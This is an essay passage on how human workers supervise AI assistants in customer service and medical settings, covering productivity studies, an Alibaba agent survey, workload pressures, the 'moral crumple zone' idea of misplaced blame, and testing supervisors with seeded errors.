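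Agents with the AI assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour, and highly skilled agents gained less than others, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that customers also expressed more positive feelings and that fewer agents left their jobs.

The fall in departures comes closest to showing how agents felt about the work, because people who believe software is overruling them would probably leave sooner. But friendlier customers could also lead agents to stay, so the fall doesn't show that agents felt in control of what they wrote.

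The researchers also found that less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. This helps supervision if the agents learned the rules from good suggestions, because they can then catch one that wrongly gives the refund period as ninety days. But they may have only learned to accept suggestions, in which case they will confidently repeat the AI's mistakes. A manager reading the transcripts may not be able to tell which has happened.

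*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, asked agents about an assistant of this kind. The reported percentages are consistent with 191 respondents.

| Statement about the AI's suggestions | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their quality is good | 6.8% | 29.3% | 63.9% |
| They are helpful to my work | 5.2% | 23.6% | 71.2% |
| They help me work faster | 4.7% | 17.8% | 77.4% |

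More agents found the suggestions fast than found them good, so some apparently worked faster with text whose quality they wouldn't vouch for. That may be harmless if they quickly corrected a rough draft, but it would be worrying if they sent the text unchanged. Other statements covered service quality, ease of work and motivation, but agents can agree with all of these and still feel that the AI is doing the talking.

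Even when agents are allowed to ignore the AI's suggestions, their freedom to do so depends on what the employer measures. Suppose an agent has 30 minutes for each issue. If the company sees a 14 percent gain in productivity and raises everyone's target to match, the agent now has about 26 minutes. Agents who prefer to write their own replies, or who check each suggestion against the policy, have to save time elsewhere. If managers can also see how often each agent rejects suggestions, some agents will accept doubtful ones to avoid having to discuss it with a manager.

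An agent with an AI assistant still handles one reply at a time, but Alibaba's Taobao workers had to supervise an AI while handling their own chats. This is far more than supervisors had to do in any of the medical arrangements. The Boston supervisors each had one chat, and the doctors who reviewed AMIE's notes could finish one case before opening the next. If a hospital copied Alibaba's staffing without its limits on what the AI may answer, each doctor would be responsible for several conversations they had barely read.

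### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the customer with the kettle comes back and complains about her ninety days. The log records that an employee clicked Approve at 3.42 p.m., but not that six other drafts were waiting or that the refund policy was on another screen, so the easiest conclusion is that the employee was careless.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly hold someone responsible for an action when that person had limited control over an automated system. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the human operator similarly absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. This can happen by accident or by design. An *Observer* column on the blog Memex applies the term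 to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and the safety driver in an Uber car.

Whether a conversation supervisor is in this position depends on the arrangement. The doctors in Boston had one patient, clear rules and an immediate way to intervene, so if they let a dangerous chat continue, it would be reasonable to ask them why. At Alan, doctors were responsible for Mo, but a patient could act on one of its messages before the doctor was due to read it. Blaming a doctor for harm in those first minutes would mean blaming them for a time limit that somebody else set.

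Draft approval is harder to judge because the doctor could have changed the message. Elish's definition concerns people with limited control, and an employer could say that a doctor who may rewrite every word has full control. If one doctor in 20 misses an error, that doctor was probably careless. But when 13 to 15 miss it, as in the faulty-draft experiment, the result suggests that most competent people would do the same under those conditions, so punishing whichever doctor was on duty won't protect the next patient.

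A ruling like the one against Air Canada protects the customer, but a company that has paid compensation can still discipline the employee whose name is in the log.

A serious objection to treating supervisors mainly as victims is that professionals check carefully because they are responsible. A doctor who knew that the hospital would take all the blame might stop reading the drafts. Most of the doctors in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* described their approach as "trust but verify" and regarded finding the AI's errors as their own duty. If doctors keep checking because they can be blamed for the AI's errors, patients may be better off with that arrangement.

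In the same interviews, some doctors admitted that they probably trusted the tool more than they should. One assumed that it recorded consultations accurately in languages the doctor didn't speak. A sense of duty can make people check what they are able to check, but it doesn't give them the language skills or time that some checks require. At Alibaba, workers were responsible for finishing each chat, yet they put less effort into chats that the algorithm had handed over because of an upset customer.

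Vedadi and colleagues told the supervising doctors to act as if they would be responsible for the patient. The doctors often added warnings and advice to seek more urgent care, while their edits to the AI's diagnoses did more harm than good. Responsibility may lead people to correct the mistakes they most fear being blamed for, which are not always the most common ones. The study did not include supervisors without this responsibility, so this explanation is only a guess.

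Supervisors can also share responsibility. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot that answers questions from community health workers in India. When it can't answer a question, it sends it to several nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply so that no one has to make the decision alone. This doesn't prevent wrong answers that the chatbot gives without sending them the question.

Before holding supervisors responsible for what an AI says, an employer could test whether they can catch its errors. It could add known errors to a practice queue, using the same speed and screens as in daily work, and count how many the staff catch. If nearly everyone catches them, it is fair to hold the few who don't responsible. If most people miss them, the employer has found the fault before a patient or customer did and is responsible for fixing it.
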